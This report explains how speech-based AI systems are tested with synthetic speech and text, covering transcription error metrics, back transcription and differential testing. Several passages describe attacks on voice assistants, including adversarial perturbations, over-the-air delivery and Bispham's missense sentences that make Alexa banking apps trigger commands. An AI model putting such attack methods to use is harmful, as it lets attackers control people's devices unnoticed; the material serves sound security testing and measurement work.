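# Testing speech-based AI systems with synthetic audio and text inputs

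## How speech systems hear, and where a test input enters

A speech-based AI system is software that people operate by talking. Examples include voice assistants such as Amazon's Alexa and Apple's Siri, dictation programs, automated telephone agents and the voice modes of chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers test these systems to find out how often they fail for ordinary users, and security researchers test them to find out whether someone could deliberately make them do things they shouldn't. Recording people is slow and expensive, so testers often type the words in, have a speech synthesiser read them, or compute a sound designed to cause an error. Whether the same failure would occur with a real person in a real room depends partly on which components the test input passed through.

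### One command, two designs

Suppose someone says "turn off the kitchen light" to a smart speaker. In the older design, called a cascade, separate components handle the command one after another. A microphone converts the sound into a stream of numbers. A small program on the device checks that stream for the wake word, a phrase such as "Alexa" that marks what follows as a command. The speech recogniser turns the rest into a transcript. A language-understanding component extracts the request from the transcript (switch off, light, kitchen), and a last component sends the instruction to the light. *The Security of Human-Computer Interaction by Speech* (Bispham, 2020) also lists a dialogue manager, which selects the system's next step, and a synthesiser, which speaks the reply.

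*SoK*, a survey of attacks on speech systems (Abdullah, Warren and colleagues, 2020), describes the stages of a typical recogniser. The recogniser picks out the stretches that contain speech, filters out high frequencies, and cuts the sound into overlapping frames of about 20 milliseconds. It then reduces each frame to the features that matter most to the human ear. A neural network gives every character a probability for each frame, and a decoder searches for the most likely words. For the word "lock", the raw output might be "llo-ockk", because the speaker's pace stretches the letters. One recording therefore has many candidate transcripts, and a small change in the sound can change which one the decoder picks.

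*Discourse-Aware Dual-Track Streaming Response for Low-Latency Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2026) reports that most practical spoken dialogue systems are still cascades, with a large language model now handling the understanding. Engineers can replace each part separately, but every stage waits for the one before it, which adds delay. A cascade also leaves a transcript that a developer can inspect. OpenAI's developer guide *Voice agents* gives the example of running a policy check on the text before the agent responds.

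An audio language model processes sound without a separate transcription step. An encoder converts the sound into vectors, and the language model processes them much as it does written words, then directly produces the reply or the instruction to the lamp. *C3* (2025), a benchmark for spoken dialogue models, points out that this design can preserve intonation, which a cascade loses at the recogniser. Some recent products combine the two designs. The voice models described in OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) take in sound and respond continuously, without waiting for the user's turn to end, and can pass harder requests to a separate model in the background.

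An audio language model can make many of the same mistakes as a cascade, even without producing a transcript. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (Billa, 2026) compared three audio language models with cascades that paired Whisper, a widely used speech recogniser, with the same language model that sits inside each audio model. Any difference in behaviour therefore had to come from how the systems handled sound. One of the three, Ultravox, behaved almost exactly like its cascade. When both got the topic of a news story wrong, they chose the same wrong topic 96% of the time. Qwen2-Audio differed far more from its cascade. When judging whether a film review was positive or negative, the two had an agreement score of 0.54, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

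Noise widened the gaps. With background babble as loud as the speech, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash lost 10.2 percentage points on the review task, while the strongest cascade lost 2.6. So a result from a cascade, or from typed text, may carry over to one audio language model but not another. The models Billa tested are all older than GPT-Live, and the speech in these word-based tasks was synthetic, so the comparison itself relies on the kind of testing this report examines.

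### Four places to enter

Testers can put their input into this chain at four points.

| Entry point | What the tester supplies | What the test skips in a cascade | What it skips in an audio language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed text | A sentence | Voice, room, microphone, wake word, recogniser | Voice, room, microphone, sound encoder |
| Audio file | A recording or a computed sound | Live speaker, room, microphone and usually the wake word | Live speaker, room, microphone |
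| Loudspeaker | The same file, played aloud near the device | Only the live speaker | Only the live speaker |
| Live human speaker | A person talking | Nothing | Nothing |

Typed text is the easiest input to test with, but it skips the most processing. In a cascade, a text test starts at the language-understanding component, so it can show what the system would do with a given transcript but not whether the recogniser would produce that transcript. Some audio language models also accept typed input, including those in the voice-agent sessions described in OpenAI's *Realtime and audio*. Typed words reach the same language model as speech but bypass the encoder. Where a voice model delegates to a second model, testing the second model with typed text also misses any mistakes in what the voice model passes to it.

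An audio file passes through the system's sound processing. Abdullah and colleagues call this route "over-line" and treat it as the easiest for an attacker, because nothing degrades the sound before it reaches the system. Playing the file over the air adds background noise and distortion from the loudspeaker and microphone, while a telephone call degrades the sound through compression and lost packets. An attack that works as a file may therefore fail over the air or by telephone.

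A test sound can enter as an audio file or through a loudspeaker, and in either case it can be a human recording, synthetic speech or a sound that no person could make. A test report that mentions only "audio input" is incomplete because it omits the kind of sound.

Besides varying in sound, live speakers hesitate, correct themselves and talk over the reply. The older voice mode of ChatGPT answered when it detected silence and often mistook a brief pause for the end of a question, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT's new voice mode will slow down if you tell it to*. A fluent one-sentence clip would seldom expose that fault. But nobody says a sentence the same way twice, so it is hard to tell whether a change in the result came from the system or the speaker. For this reason, OpenAI advises developers to start with fixed synthetic speech for repeatable comparisons, then use human recordings,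 and then a simulated caller that holds a whole conversation.

*On The Landscape of Spoken Language Models* (2025) describes speech recognisers as models of the probability of text given speech, and synthesisers as the reverse, models of the probability of speech given text. Synthetic speech is convenient for testing because the tester wrote the text and so already has the correct transcript. Voice cloning adds another input, a sample of a particular person's voice, and the synthesiser produces new sentences in a similar voice. Synthetic speech can differ from human speech in ways that a casual listener may not mind. *Synthesizing Speech Test Cases with Text-to-Speech?* (Lau, Tan and colleagues, 2023) mentions reduced variation in pitch, loudness and timing, and the absence of some of the redundant cues in natural speech. Recognisers learn mostly from human recordings, so their training may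 not have covered synthetic speech.

### Word error rate

The usual score for a recogniser is the word error rate. A scoring program lines up the recogniser's transcript with the correct one, using as few edits as possible, and counts the substituted words (S), deleted words (D) and inserted words (I). With N words in the correct transcript,

WER = (S + D + I) / N.

If a system transcribes "turn off the kitchen light" as "turn on the kitchen light", one of the five words is wrong, so the word error rate is 1/5, or 20%. The action is the reverse of what the user wanted. If the transcript is "turn off kitchen lights", one word is missing and another is wrong, so the rate is 2/5, or 40%, but the right lamp probably still goes off. The harmless transcript has twice the error rate of the harmful one. The rate can exceed 100% because inserted words also count as errors.

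Scores also depend on how researchers standardise transcripts before comparing them, so two studies can report different scores for the same recogniser. Lau and colleagues converted their transcripts to lower case, removed punctuation other than apostrophes, expanded abbreviations and spelled out numerals, so that "1" in place of "one" would not count as a mistake.

A low word error rate can still leave errors in many commands. In 2016 Microsoft Research reported a rate of 5.9% on a standard set of conversational speech, which Bispham describes as matching professional transcribers. If each word had a 5.9% chance of error, independently of the others, about 26% of five-word commands would contain at least one error (1 − 0.941⁵). Real errors tend to cluster, so the share would probably be lower, and recognisers have improved since. The word error rate also does not distinguish errors on "the"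 from errors on "off".

The effect of a wrong word depends on the task. Billa ran one cascade with a large version of Whisper and another with a small, less accurate version. The two gave nearly the same answers on the word-based classification tasks. A news story, for example, has many words that indicate its topic. Transcription errors mattered more for film reviews, where 66% of the errors that Ultravox shared with its matching cascade involved a damaged transcript. Billa notes that one dropped negation can flip the sentiment. Systems can also fail when the transcript is correct, as in 81% of the shared errors on the news stories. Spoken commands are short and often depend on a single word, so they probably resemble the reviews more than the news. That is a good reason to check the outcome itself. For a booking assistant, OpenAI recommends listening to the confirmation and then looking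 up whether the right appointment was saved.

### Average case, worst case and attack success rate

Testers usually use word error rate for average-case testing, which estimates how often the system fails on inputs drawn from some population of speech. Worst-case testing looks for the most damaging input within a permitted set, such as all sounds below a certain loudness. If L(x) is the harm done by input x, average-case testing estimates the expected value of L(x) over a distribution of inputs, and worst-case testing looks for the maximum of L(x) over the permitted set. A recogniser can do very well on average and still fail badly on its worst input. Finding one damaging input proves that such inputs exist, but a search that finds none may only have been too short.

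The common score for deliberate attacks is the attack success rate, the share of attempted attacks that produce the outcome the attacker wanted, under a stated rule for counting attempts. Papers abbreviate both this and automatic speech recognition to "ASR". A targeted attack aims for a particular transcript or action, while an untargeted attack aims for anything other than the correct one. Targeted attacks are much harder: getting a recogniser to write "open" when the speaker said "lock" is more difficult than getting it to write anything but "lock".

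The rule for counting successes can affect a reported success rate more than anything else does. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) re-examined a study of jailbreaks, prompts that get a language model to comply with requests it should refuse. The study reported 89% success for its own method and 31% for a rival, but it had given its own method 392 responses per request and picked the most promising, while the rival got a single response. An attack that works 1% of the time on each independent try will work at least once in 392 tries with probability 1 − 0.99³⁹², which is about 98%. Both ways of counting are valid, but it is a mistake to compare a rate from one with a rate from the other. The 98% rate matters for an attacker who can retry all night, and the 1% rate matters for one who gets a single chance as the victim walks past.

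A person or program also has to decide whether each attack succeeded, and can get it wrong. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which half of the attacks succeed against each of two systems, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. The measured success rates are still 60% for one system and 46% for the other, because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on each. With voice systems, testers must also choose whether to count an attack as successful when the recogniser writes the attacker's words or only when the device acts on them. The first criterion will often be easier to meet.

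An attack's success also depends on what the attacker knows. Abdullah and colleagues define a white-box attacker as one who knows every stage of the recogniser, including the network's internal weights, and can calculate which tiny changes to a sound (an adversarial perturbation) will push the transcript in a chosen direction. A black-box attacker knows only what the system is for, such as transcribing English, and has to learn the rest by sending in sounds and reading the output. Grey-box access lies between the two. A no-box attacker doesn't even know what the system is for; their example is a caller trying to defeat a telephone surveillance system that the caller can never query. Queries can cost money and may alert the operator, so a black-box result means little without the number of queries it took. White-box tests help a developer find the worst case before anyone else does, but they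 overstate what an outsider could do to a closed product unless a sound computed on one model also works on another.

### Claims about users and claims about attackers

Testers use these measurements to support two different claims. The first is that people who talk to the system will meet a given failure, perhaps at a given rate. To support this claim, the test speech must resemble users' speech in whatever respect causes the failure. If a recogniser fails on a drug name because the name is missing from its vocabulary, a synthetic voice will probably expose the fault as well as a human one would. If it fails because of the synthesiser's odd timing, the failure is a false alarm and will disappear when a person says the same words. A pass can also mislead, because a system that copes with a clear synthetic voice may still fail when someone with a strong accent speaks beside a running tap.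 A claim about rates also requires a representative mix of voices, rooms and requests, so a single recording can't support it.

The second claim is about attackers, so it depends on whether an attacker could make the sound and deliver it, not on whether the sound resembles ordinary speech. A service that accepts uploaded recordings can be attacked with an audio file, but an attack on a smart speaker has to work after the sound has travelled through the air, and it may also have to go unnoticed by anyone in the room. Bispham observes that access by sound is harder to control than physical access, which locks restrict, or network access, which firewalls restrict, and cites advice to keep Amazon's Echo speakers away from doors and windows. As early as 2014, the security company AVG was demonstrating how smart televisions and voice assistants might respond to synthesised commands.

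The wording of the second claim determines how much evidence it needs. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish attack testing meant to show that an attack is possible from attack testing meant to measure something. One working example under realistic conditions is enough to show that an attack is possible. If the claim is that one assistant is safer than another, the tester needs matching attempts and access, and a judge whose errors do not favour either side.

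The same synthetic recording can therefore be poor evidence for one claim and good evidence for the other. If a recogniser transcribes a synthetic "turn off" as "turn on" but gets every human speaker right, the developer can reasonably give that failure a low priority. But if a synthetic voice played through an open window gets the assistant to unlock the front door, the developer can't dismiss the failure on the grounds that the voice was synthetic.

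## Tests that feed in text or simulated transcription errors

In a text-fed test, a developer types the words that the recogniser would normally supply. If the assistant picks the wrong action, the recogniser can't be at fault, because it never ran. Developers can also repeat thousands of typed requests after every software update and compare the results.

The weakness of text input is that the tester assumes what the transcript will be, and if the sentence is strange, there may be no sound that a recogniser would transcribe that way. To make the text more realistic, testers add the kinds of errors that recognisers make, either by applying rules or by running a real recogniser on synthetic speech.

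### Clean text and text altered by rule

Clean text provides the baseline. *Back Transcription as a Method for Evaluating Robustness of Natural Language Understanding* (Kubis, Skórzewski and colleagues, 2023) reports results for three models trained on typed requests to a virtual assistant. One model picks the domain, such as email or music, another picks the intent, such as sending a message, and the third fills the slots, which are details such as a name or a time. On 2,974 clean test requests, the models got 92% of the domains and 88% of the intents right. Better speech recognition wouldn't fix the wrong intents, about one in eight, because those requests had no transcription errors.

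The simplest way to imitate a transcription error is to swap a word for one that sounds the same. *Robustness of Prompting* (2025) does this to typed maths problems, for example changing "be" to "bee", to see whether language models still solve them. Error tables replace individual sounds instead of whole words. *Towards Accurate Phonetic Error Detection Through Phoneme Similarity Modeling* (2025) uses a list of sound pairs, such as L and T, to make these replacements. It turns the altered words into training speech for an error detector, but a tester could use the same kind of substitutions to create faulty transcripts.

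Rules like these let the tester control exactly how many errors go in and where, but they can also produce errors that a recogniser would seldom make. A recogniser's decoder takes neighbouring words into account, so it would rarely write "bee" in a sentence about someone's age. Ideally, the table or word list should come from the mistakes of the recogniser that the product will use.

*Robustness Testing of Language Understanding in Task-Oriented Dialog* (2020) compared simulated alterations with real speech. BERT, a language model often adapted for such tasks, scored 93.4 on the original text and 87.0 on average after the alterations, a drop of about 6 points. The researchers then collected 240 spoken requests from real people and transcribed them with the speech recogniser DeepSpeech2. BERT scored 65.2 on these transcripts, about 28 points below its score on the original text.

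Transcription errors don't account for all of that difference. The speakers phrased the requests in their own words, and one spoken request could combine several problems that the simulation had applied separately. Training BERT on text with simulated errors still raised its score on the real requests by about 4 points, to 69.1, but most of the loss remained.

### Back transcription step by step

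Back transcription replaces the rules with a real recogniser. It starts from written requests whose correct answers the tester already knows, so it needs no human recordings:

1. A speech synthesiser reads each written request into an audio file.
2. A recogniser transcribes the file.
3. The language-understanding model processes both the original request and the new transcript.

Suppose the written request is "email Amy" and the transcript reads "mail Emmy". Kubis and colleagues saw both errors in their experiments, though not necessarily in the same request. The model might still pick the right intent, sending an email, but fill in the wrong recipient. The tester can compare the model's answers before and after back transcription with each other and with the correct answer.

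The difference between two accuracy figures can understate how many answers changed. With the synthesiser FastSpeech 2 and the recogniser Whisper, intent accuracy fell from 88% to 82%, a net loss of 160 correct answers. In total, 228 answers changed: 176 went from right to wrong, 16 from wrong to right, and 36 from one wrong answer to another. Those 36 changes don't affect accuracy, but they can still matter because a later component may act on whichever answer it receives.

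Kubis and colleagues therefore define six robustness scores. The strictest, R₁₂₃, is

R₁₂₃ = (requests with a changed transcript but the same answer) / (all requests with a changed transcript).

The published counts imply that 1,150 of the 2,974 transcripts differed from the original, and that 922 of those still produced the same intent. The score is 922/1,150, or about 0.80. All six scores penalise a change from right to wrong, but differ in how they treat the other two kinds.

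| Score | Wrong to a different wrong answer | Wrong to right | Intent score with FastSpeech 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R₁₂₃ | Counts against the model | Counts against the model | 0.802 |
| R₁₃ | Left out | Counts against the model | 0.816 |
| R₁₂ | Counts against the model | Left out | 0.813 |
| R₁ | Left out | Left out | 0.828 |
| R₁₂₃₊ | Counts against the model | Counts in its favour | 0.816 |
| R₁₃₊ | Left out | Counts in its favour | 0.831 |

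R₁ suits a developer who is updating the recogniser and wants to know how many correct answers the new version breaks. R₁₂₃ suits a product that should respond identically to typed and spoken requests. For intents, the choice of measure changes the score by only 3 points. Slots score much lower on every measure, between 0.34 and 0.42 with FastSpeech 2, partly because a change in any one detail makes the whole answer count as changed.

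The method also helps trace a changed answer to a changed word. A program lines up the original request with the transcript and describes each difference as an edit, such as "replace 'max' with 'macs'". A logistic regression, a statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes, then uses the edits to predict whether the answer got worse. Edits with the largest coefficients are most strongly associated with worse answers.

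Of the 20 errors that the regression ranked as most harmful, between 14 and 16 were not among the 20 most frequent. With FastSpeech 2, the most frequent error was transcribing "Olly" as "Ollie", which wasn't on the harmful list, while transcribing "macs" as "max" was. A developer who fixed errors in order of frequency would spend much of the effort on harmless ones.

A coefficient doesn't prove that a particular word caused the failure. Two errors may tend to occur together, and a rare name may appear in only a few requests. To confirm the cause, a tester could correct one word in the transcript and run the model again.

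The synthesiser, rather than the recogniser, may also have made the mistake. Kubis and colleagues had an annotator listen to a sample of the clips whose transcripts had changed, without knowing which text was the original. The annotator judged that 16 of 115 clips from one synthesiser, FastSpeech 2, and 19 of 121 from the other, Tacotron 2, sounded closer to the faulty transcript than to the intended words. So around 15% of these apparent recognition errors were probably mispronunciations by the synthesiser, and would be false alarms for people who say the words correctly.

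### The check against human recordings

Kubis and colleagues checked their scores against SLURP, a collection of requests that more than a hundred people recorded in home or office conditions. They ran the recordings through Whisper and compared the results with back transcriptions of the same requests. The word error rate was 0.1625 for the human speech, 0.1121 for Tacotron 2 and 0.1165 for FastSpeech 2, so Whisper made about 40% more errors on the human recordings. But the robustness scores differed by only 0.03 on average and at most 0.08. For intents, R₁₂₃ was 0.82 with human speech, 0.83 with Tacotron 2 and 0.80 with FastSpeech 2.

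Both results can hold because the robustness scores leave out every request that the recogniser transcribed perfectly. They measure how often the answer survives once the transcript has changed, not how often the transcript changes. The share of all requests whose answer changes is

(share of transcripts that changed) × (1 − R₁₂₃).

Suppose the transcript changes in 50% of requests with human speech and 40% with synthetic speech, and R₁₂₃ is 0.80 for both. The answer then changes in 10% of the human requests and 8% of the synthetic ones. The word error rate also counts every wrong word, while the robustness scores count a transcript with five wrong words as one changed transcript. Back transcription with Whisper therefore gave a fair estimate of how much damage a faulty transcript does, but underestimated how often users would get one.

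The paper's appendix repeats the comparison with another recogniser, wav2vec 2.0, and finds much weaker agreement for domains. R₁₂₃ was 0.65 with human speech but 0.78 with FastSpeech 2 and 0.80 with Tacotron 2, so the synthetic test made the system look considerably more robust than it was. The slot scores stayed close. The domain gap may exist because both the synthesisers and this version of wav2vec 2.0 were trained on audiobook recordings, so the synthetic voices resembled the speech that the recogniser handled best. The paper's general claim that synthetic speech can replace recordings without a significant change in outcomes is too broad. A developer would need to repeat the check with a sample of human speech for each recogniser.

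### Artificial and natural errors in NoiseQA

*NoiseQA* (Ravichander, Dalmia and colleagues, 2021) measured the total effect of transcription errors on users' questions, including how often the errors occur. It used 1,190 written questions whose answers appear in a given passage. For the artificial version, Google's synthesiser read the questions aloud and Google's recogniser transcribed them. For the natural version, three people read the questions aloud and the same recogniser transcribed the recordings. The word error rate was 17% for the synthetic speech and 31% for the human speech. The recogniser and the synthetic voice were both set for American English, which probably helped the synthetic version.

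Four question-answering models then took the transcripts as input. The F1 scores below measure, on a scale from 0 to 100, how closely the words of an answer match those of the correct answer.

| Model | Clean text | Transcripts of synthetic speech | Transcripts of human speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 72.0 | 66.4 | 57.6 |
| BiDAF-ELMo | 75.4 | 70.3 | 62.5 |
| BERT | 84.7 | 77.0 | 67.1 |
| RoBERTa | 84.4 | 81.4 | 73.6 |

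Synthetic speech ranked the models correctly but greatly understated their losses. BERT lost 7.6 points on synthetic speech and 17.5 on human speech, while RoBERTa lost 3.0 and 10.8. The two models scored almost the same on clean text, so the synthetic test would have helped a developer choose RoBERTa, but it would also have made them far too optimistic about how well RoBERTa would handle questions people asked aloud.

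This is consistent with the close scores on SLURP. Ravichander and colleagues averaged over every question, so the more frequent errors in human speech directly lowered their results. The robustness scores cover only changed transcripts, which removes that effect.

Artificial errors can also be harsher than natural ones. The same study simulated typing mistakes by corrupting about a quarter of the words, and compared them with the mistakes of three people who retyped the questions without seeing what they typed. BERT scored 73.6 on the artificial typos and 81.8 on the real ones. The tester had set the rate of artificial typos too high to match human typing. With synthetic speech, the tester doesn't set the number of errors, which depends on the synthesiser and the recogniser.

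The researchers also looked at 50 questions that BERT answered correctly from clean text but got wrong from speech transcripts. In 14% of them, only the punctuation differed. Adding a question mark to the end of each transcript of human speech raised BERT's score by 6.5 points. Another 28% of the transcripts were meaningless, and others had gained or lost a name. Only 4% of the failures came from replacing a word with one that sounds the same. A test that relied on sound-alike swaps would therefore have missed nearly all of these failures, and a test that used typed questions with perfect punctuation would have missed the ones caused by punctuation.

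Training BERT on questions with synthetic speech errors raised its score on human speech from 67.1 to 75.9. Synthetic and natural errors must therefore have something in common, even though their frequency differs.

### Bispham's missense experiments

The tests so far concern ordinary users. An attacker could look for cases where the transcript is right but the assistant mistakes an innocent sentence for a command. Bispham calls this a missense attack. In the nonsense-word attacks in the same thesis, by contrast, the recogniser transcribes meaningless sounds as a command. The missense experiments had three stages, one with typed input and two with spoken input.

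In *Nonsense Attacks on Google Assistant and Missense Attacks on Amazon Alexa* (2019), Bispham, Agrafiotis and Goldsmith built a mock banking application for Alexa as a proof of concept and tested it with speech in Amazon's development environment. The application reported an account balance in response to "What is a currant", because Alexa transcribed "currant" as "current". It also reported the balance in response to "How much ice-cream do I have", which contains no sound-alike but differs from "how much money do I have" by one word.

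Bispham then typed the sentences in a pilot experiment with two mock banking assistants, one built on Alexa and one on the open-source system RASA NLU. She excluded sound-alikes with different spellings because they would have brought recognition errors back into the test. Some sentences replaced a command word with an unrelated one. Others reused the command's words in a different sense. For example, "your card is an ace" triggered the command to block a stolen card on both systems. Sentences of this second kind worked in four of five attempts on the Alexa application and two of five on RASA NLU. Both systems had correctly rejected five harmless, unrelated sentences, so they weren't accepting every input.

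In the main experiment, ten fluent English speakers wrote sentences that reused the words of 21 joke commands built into Alexa, and one person spoke them to an Echo Dot smart speaker from about two feet away. Bispham kept only the results in which Alexa had transcribed all the main words correctly. Of these 147 results, 15 triggered the intended command. For example, "It may force me to be with you" got the reply to "May the Force be with you". Sentences that reused all the command's main words and added no new ones succeeded in 10 of 40 cases, compared with 5 of 107 for the rest.

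Bispham discarded the faulty transcripts, which isolated errors in language understanding almost as cleanly as a typed test would have. The experiment also showed, as a typed test could not, that a human voice could produce the remaining transcripts on a real device. The figure of 15 out of 147 leaves out every attempt in which transcription of the main words failed, so it is not the success rate of a spoken attack. The people who wrote the sentences also knew which command they were trying to trigger.

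It is less clear that the attacks would go unnoticed. Bispham argues that people rarely become aware of a word's other meanings when context makes one meaning obvious, and cites the psychologist George Miller's example that someone who hears "He nailed the board across the window" doesn't think of other kinds of board. That is plausible, but the listening tests in her thesis covered the nonsense words, and she describes none for the missense sentences. Some of the successful sentences, such as "rock the paper and scissors", are so close to the command that a listener might well notice. Bispham also acknowledges that the attacks don't deal with the wake word, and saying "Alexa" first makes it fairly obvious that a command will follow.

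In an informal trial, Alexa responded to "buy a coin for a flip" by adding an item to a shopping basket instead of flipping a coin. These experiments date from 2020 or earlier, before large language models became common in voice assistants, so their success rates are a poor guide to current products.

### The same request as text and as speech

An audio language model produces no intermediate transcript in which a tester could insert transcription errors, but the tester can give the model the same question in typed and spoken form. *Understanding the Modality Gap* (2025) defines the gap as a model's overall score on text minus its score on speech. *Minimizing Modality Gap from the Input Side* (2026) instead defines it by comparing the audio model's score on speech with the text score of the language model it was built from. That comparison is useful for judging whether adding speech has lowered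 performance overall, but it involves two models, so the gap also includes any change that training made to the model's handling of text.

The choice of text baseline can change the conclusion. *Closing the Modality Reasoning Gap for Speech Large Language Models* (2026) trained the audio language model Qwen2.5-Omni to reason better about spoken questions. After training, the model scored 76.8% on speech and 78.6% on text, a gap of 1.7 points. Its text score before training was 76.2%, so the gap would seem to have disappeared if the new speech score were compared with the old text score. Phi-4-MM showed the same pattern, reaching 79.8% on speech after training while its text score rose from 78.4% to 83.8%.

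*Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence* (2026) tested four models on matched questions, and all four did worse on speech than on text. For Qwen2.5-Omni, the study also ran the spoken questions through a cascade, which transcribes speech and answers from the transcript. On BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, the cascade scored 7.5 points higher than Qwen2.5-Omni did on speech and 5.3 points lower than it did on correct text. Typed questions would therefore have overstated the model's performance on speech by 12.8 points, and questions with real transcription errors by 7.5. One task, Web of Lies, accounted for most of the overall gap.

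On SpeechMMLU, a set of spoken knowledge questions, the cascade did worse than the audio model on speech. Testing with transcription errors can therefore understate or overstate the effect of speech, depending on the task. The study can't fully separate the causes, because the cascade changes both the words and the form in which the model receives them. But mistranscribed words alone probably don't explain the BBH result, because Whisper's average word error rate was only 4.65% in a sample of 200 questions.

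Most written tests also need some filtering before anyone can read them aloud. *Voxtral* (2025), a paper on an audio model, turned three written benchmarks into synthetic speech, but used only the prompts that were suitable for speaking, which had plain wording or simple numerals. The results therefore give little evidence of how people would cope with reading a formula or a block of code aloud.

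Tests of longer conversations need the same kind of pairing. *Do Multi-Turn Conversational Capabilities Carry Over from Text to Speech?* (2026) uses the same 354 conversations in text and speech across ten languages, with 1,404 pass-or-fail criteria. One of its measures, survival, covers only the criteria that a model met in the reference version. Much like R₁, it measures how many correct results remain after the input changes.

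All these comparisons assume that the typed and spoken versions of a question are equivalent. *Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence* found that models did better on speech than on text when the sound of the voice affected the answer. For example, typing out the words removes the evidence a model needs to tell whether the speaker sounds angry.

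## Test cases generated from text by speech synthesis

Back transcription uses synthetic speech to get realistic transcripts for a language-understanding model. The same synthetic speech can also test the recogniser. When a transcript differs from the written sentence, the tester needs to know whether the recogniser or the synthesiser caused the error, preferably without listening to thousands of clips.

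### CrossASR and differential testing

Asyrofi, Thung and colleagues (2020), in *CrossASR*, use other recognisers to separate the two. Their tool applies differential testing, a software-testing method that gives several programs the same input and looks for disagreements. It works in a loop:

1. The tool picks a batch of written sentences and standardises them, for example by spelling out numbers.
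2. A synthesiser reads each sentence into an audio file.
3. Every recogniser in a panel transcribes the file.
4. The tool compares each transcript with the original sentence and labels the result.
5. A text classifier learns from the results so far which sentences tend to cause failures, and the tool uses it to choose the next batch.

A recogniser succeeds if its transcript matches the sentence exactly. It fails if its transcript is wrong but at least one other recogniser's is right. DeepSpeech, for instance, failed on "they can be consulted without difficulty" because it wrote "controlled" instead of "consulted". If every recogniser gets the sentence wrong, the tool labels the case indeterminable, since the synthesiser may have garbled the words.

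The rule for failures makes sense because if one recogniser recovers the exact sentence, the words must be audible in the clip. The rule for indeterminable cases is much more wasteful. In one of the paper's examples, four recognisers each made a different mistake in a sentence about farmers' incomes, and CrossASR recorded none of these faults, even though a human listener understood every word.

Such cases may be common. The researchers ran 20,000 sentences from European Parliament proceedings through four synthesisers and four recognisers, which gave 320,000 results. Of these, 33,618 were failures, 25,806 were successes and 260,576, or 81%, were indeterminable. With Espeak, the least natural of the synthesisers, 98% of results were indeterminable and the tool found 1,064 failures, compared with 13,572 for Google's synthesiser. Switching from Google's voice to Espeak would therefore reduce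 the number of failures found by more than 90%, even if no recogniser had improved.

The number of failures also depends on which recognisers are in the panel. *CrossASR++* (Asyrofi, Yang and Lo, 2021), an extended version of the tool, added a fifth recogniser, wav2vec 2.0, to the original four. Each of the original four then gained between 80 and 88 failures. DeepSpeech, for example, rose from 319 to 399, and DeepSpeech2 from 217 to 303. Similar increases would be expected if wav2vec 2.0 correctly transcribed about that many clips that the other four had all got wrong, because each such clip turns four indeterminable results into four failures.

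To check the labels, a native English speaker who was not an author listened to 395 of the failures from the 2020 experiment. In 12 (3%), the recogniser wasn't clearly at fault. Sometimes the synthesiser had said "reduces" instead of "produces", and sometimes the only difference was "tax payers" for "taxpayers". So CrossASR is good at finding clips that a person can understand and a recogniser can't, but the check doesn't establish that the recogniser would also fail if a person spoke the sentence.

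### Metamorphic testing

Metamorphic testing needs neither a panel nor a correct transcript. The tester takes an existing recording x, applies a change T that shouldn't affect the words, such as adding quiet background noise, and checks whether the recogniser f gives the same transcript:

f(T(x)) = f(x).

*ASRTest* (Ji, Feng and colleagues, 2022) makes three kinds of changes to audio, as described by Lau and colleagues: altering characteristics of the speech, adding noise, and simulating the echo of a room. Ji and colleagues tested four recognition models on four datasets, and retraining the models on the altered audio improved recognition by 19.1% on average.

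The two methods miss different faults. If a recogniser transcribes "turn off" as "turn on" both before and after the change, it passes the metamorphic test, because the test only measures consistency. CrossASR would catch the error as long as another recogniser got the sentence right. But CrossASR tests each sentence only as the synthesiser reads it, usually in a clean voice with no background sound, so it won't detect that a recogniser fails when a fan is running.

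A metamorphic test can also wrongly count an error against the recogniser if the change is too strong, such as noise so loud that nobody could make out the words. *AequeVox* (2021), a metamorphic tool that compares how well recognisers serve different groups of speakers, therefore checks whether people can still understand the altered audio. *SR-MT* applied metamorphic testing to commercial recognisers from iFLYTEK, Baidu and Google. On average, they got 13.5% of words wrong when the speech was 10 decibels stronger than the noise.

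### False alarms

Lau and colleagues tested whether failures on synthetic speech also occur with human speech. They took 9,925 sentences from LJ Speech, which has recordings of a single reader, and 12,000 from LibriSpeech, which has audiobook recordings of many readers. Four synthesisers converted every sentence to speech, and five recognisers transcribed both the synthetic clips and the original recordings.

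They counted a false alarm when a recogniser transcribed the human recording correctly but got the synthetic clip wrong, and at least one other recogniser also got that clip wrong. The last condition is meant to confirm that the clip was the problem. It makes the count conservative, because it excludes clips that only one recogniser got wrong, even if that recogniser transcribed the human recording correctly and so failed only on synthetic speech.

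The percentages below are calculated from the published counts. Each is a share of all the synthetic clips the recogniser transcribed, including those it got right.

| Recogniser | LJ Speech | LibriSpeech | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSpeech | 11.0% | 28.8% | 20.8% |
| DeepSpeech2 | 21.0% | 41.6% | 32.3% |
| Vosk | 21.0% | 5.8% | 12.7% |
| wav2letter++ | 18.6% | 31.8% | 25.8% |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 22.9% | 43.4% | 34.2% |

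The paper's abstract gives false-alarm rates of 21% to 34% for all five recognisers, which contradicts the paper's own figure of 12.71% for Vosk. The abstract probably uses Vosk's rate on LJ Speech alone, which is 21%, because Lau and colleagues excluded its LibriSpeech results from their analysis after it did so badly on the human recordings in that dataset. A low false-alarm rate is not evidence of a good recogniser, because a sentence can count as a false alarm only if the recogniser gets the human version right. A recogniser that failed on every sentence would therefore have a rate of zero.

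The false-alarm rate also depended on the synthesiser. Over both collections, it was 17% with Google's synthesiser, 24% with GlowTTS, 28% with Festival and 32% with Espeak. Five of the authors rated ten clips from each on a scale from 1 to 5. Google and GlowTTS both scored 4.6, so clips that sound equally good to people can still cause false alarms at different rates.

Similar word error rates on synthetic and human speech don't rule out false alarms either. On LJ Speech, wav2vec 2.0 had an average word error rate of 0.08 on Google's synthetic voice and 0.078 on the human reader, yet 850 of the 9,925 sentences (8.6%) were false alarms. For the averages to be this close, wav2vec 2.0 must have made errors on other sentences in the human recordings, or more errors per sentence.

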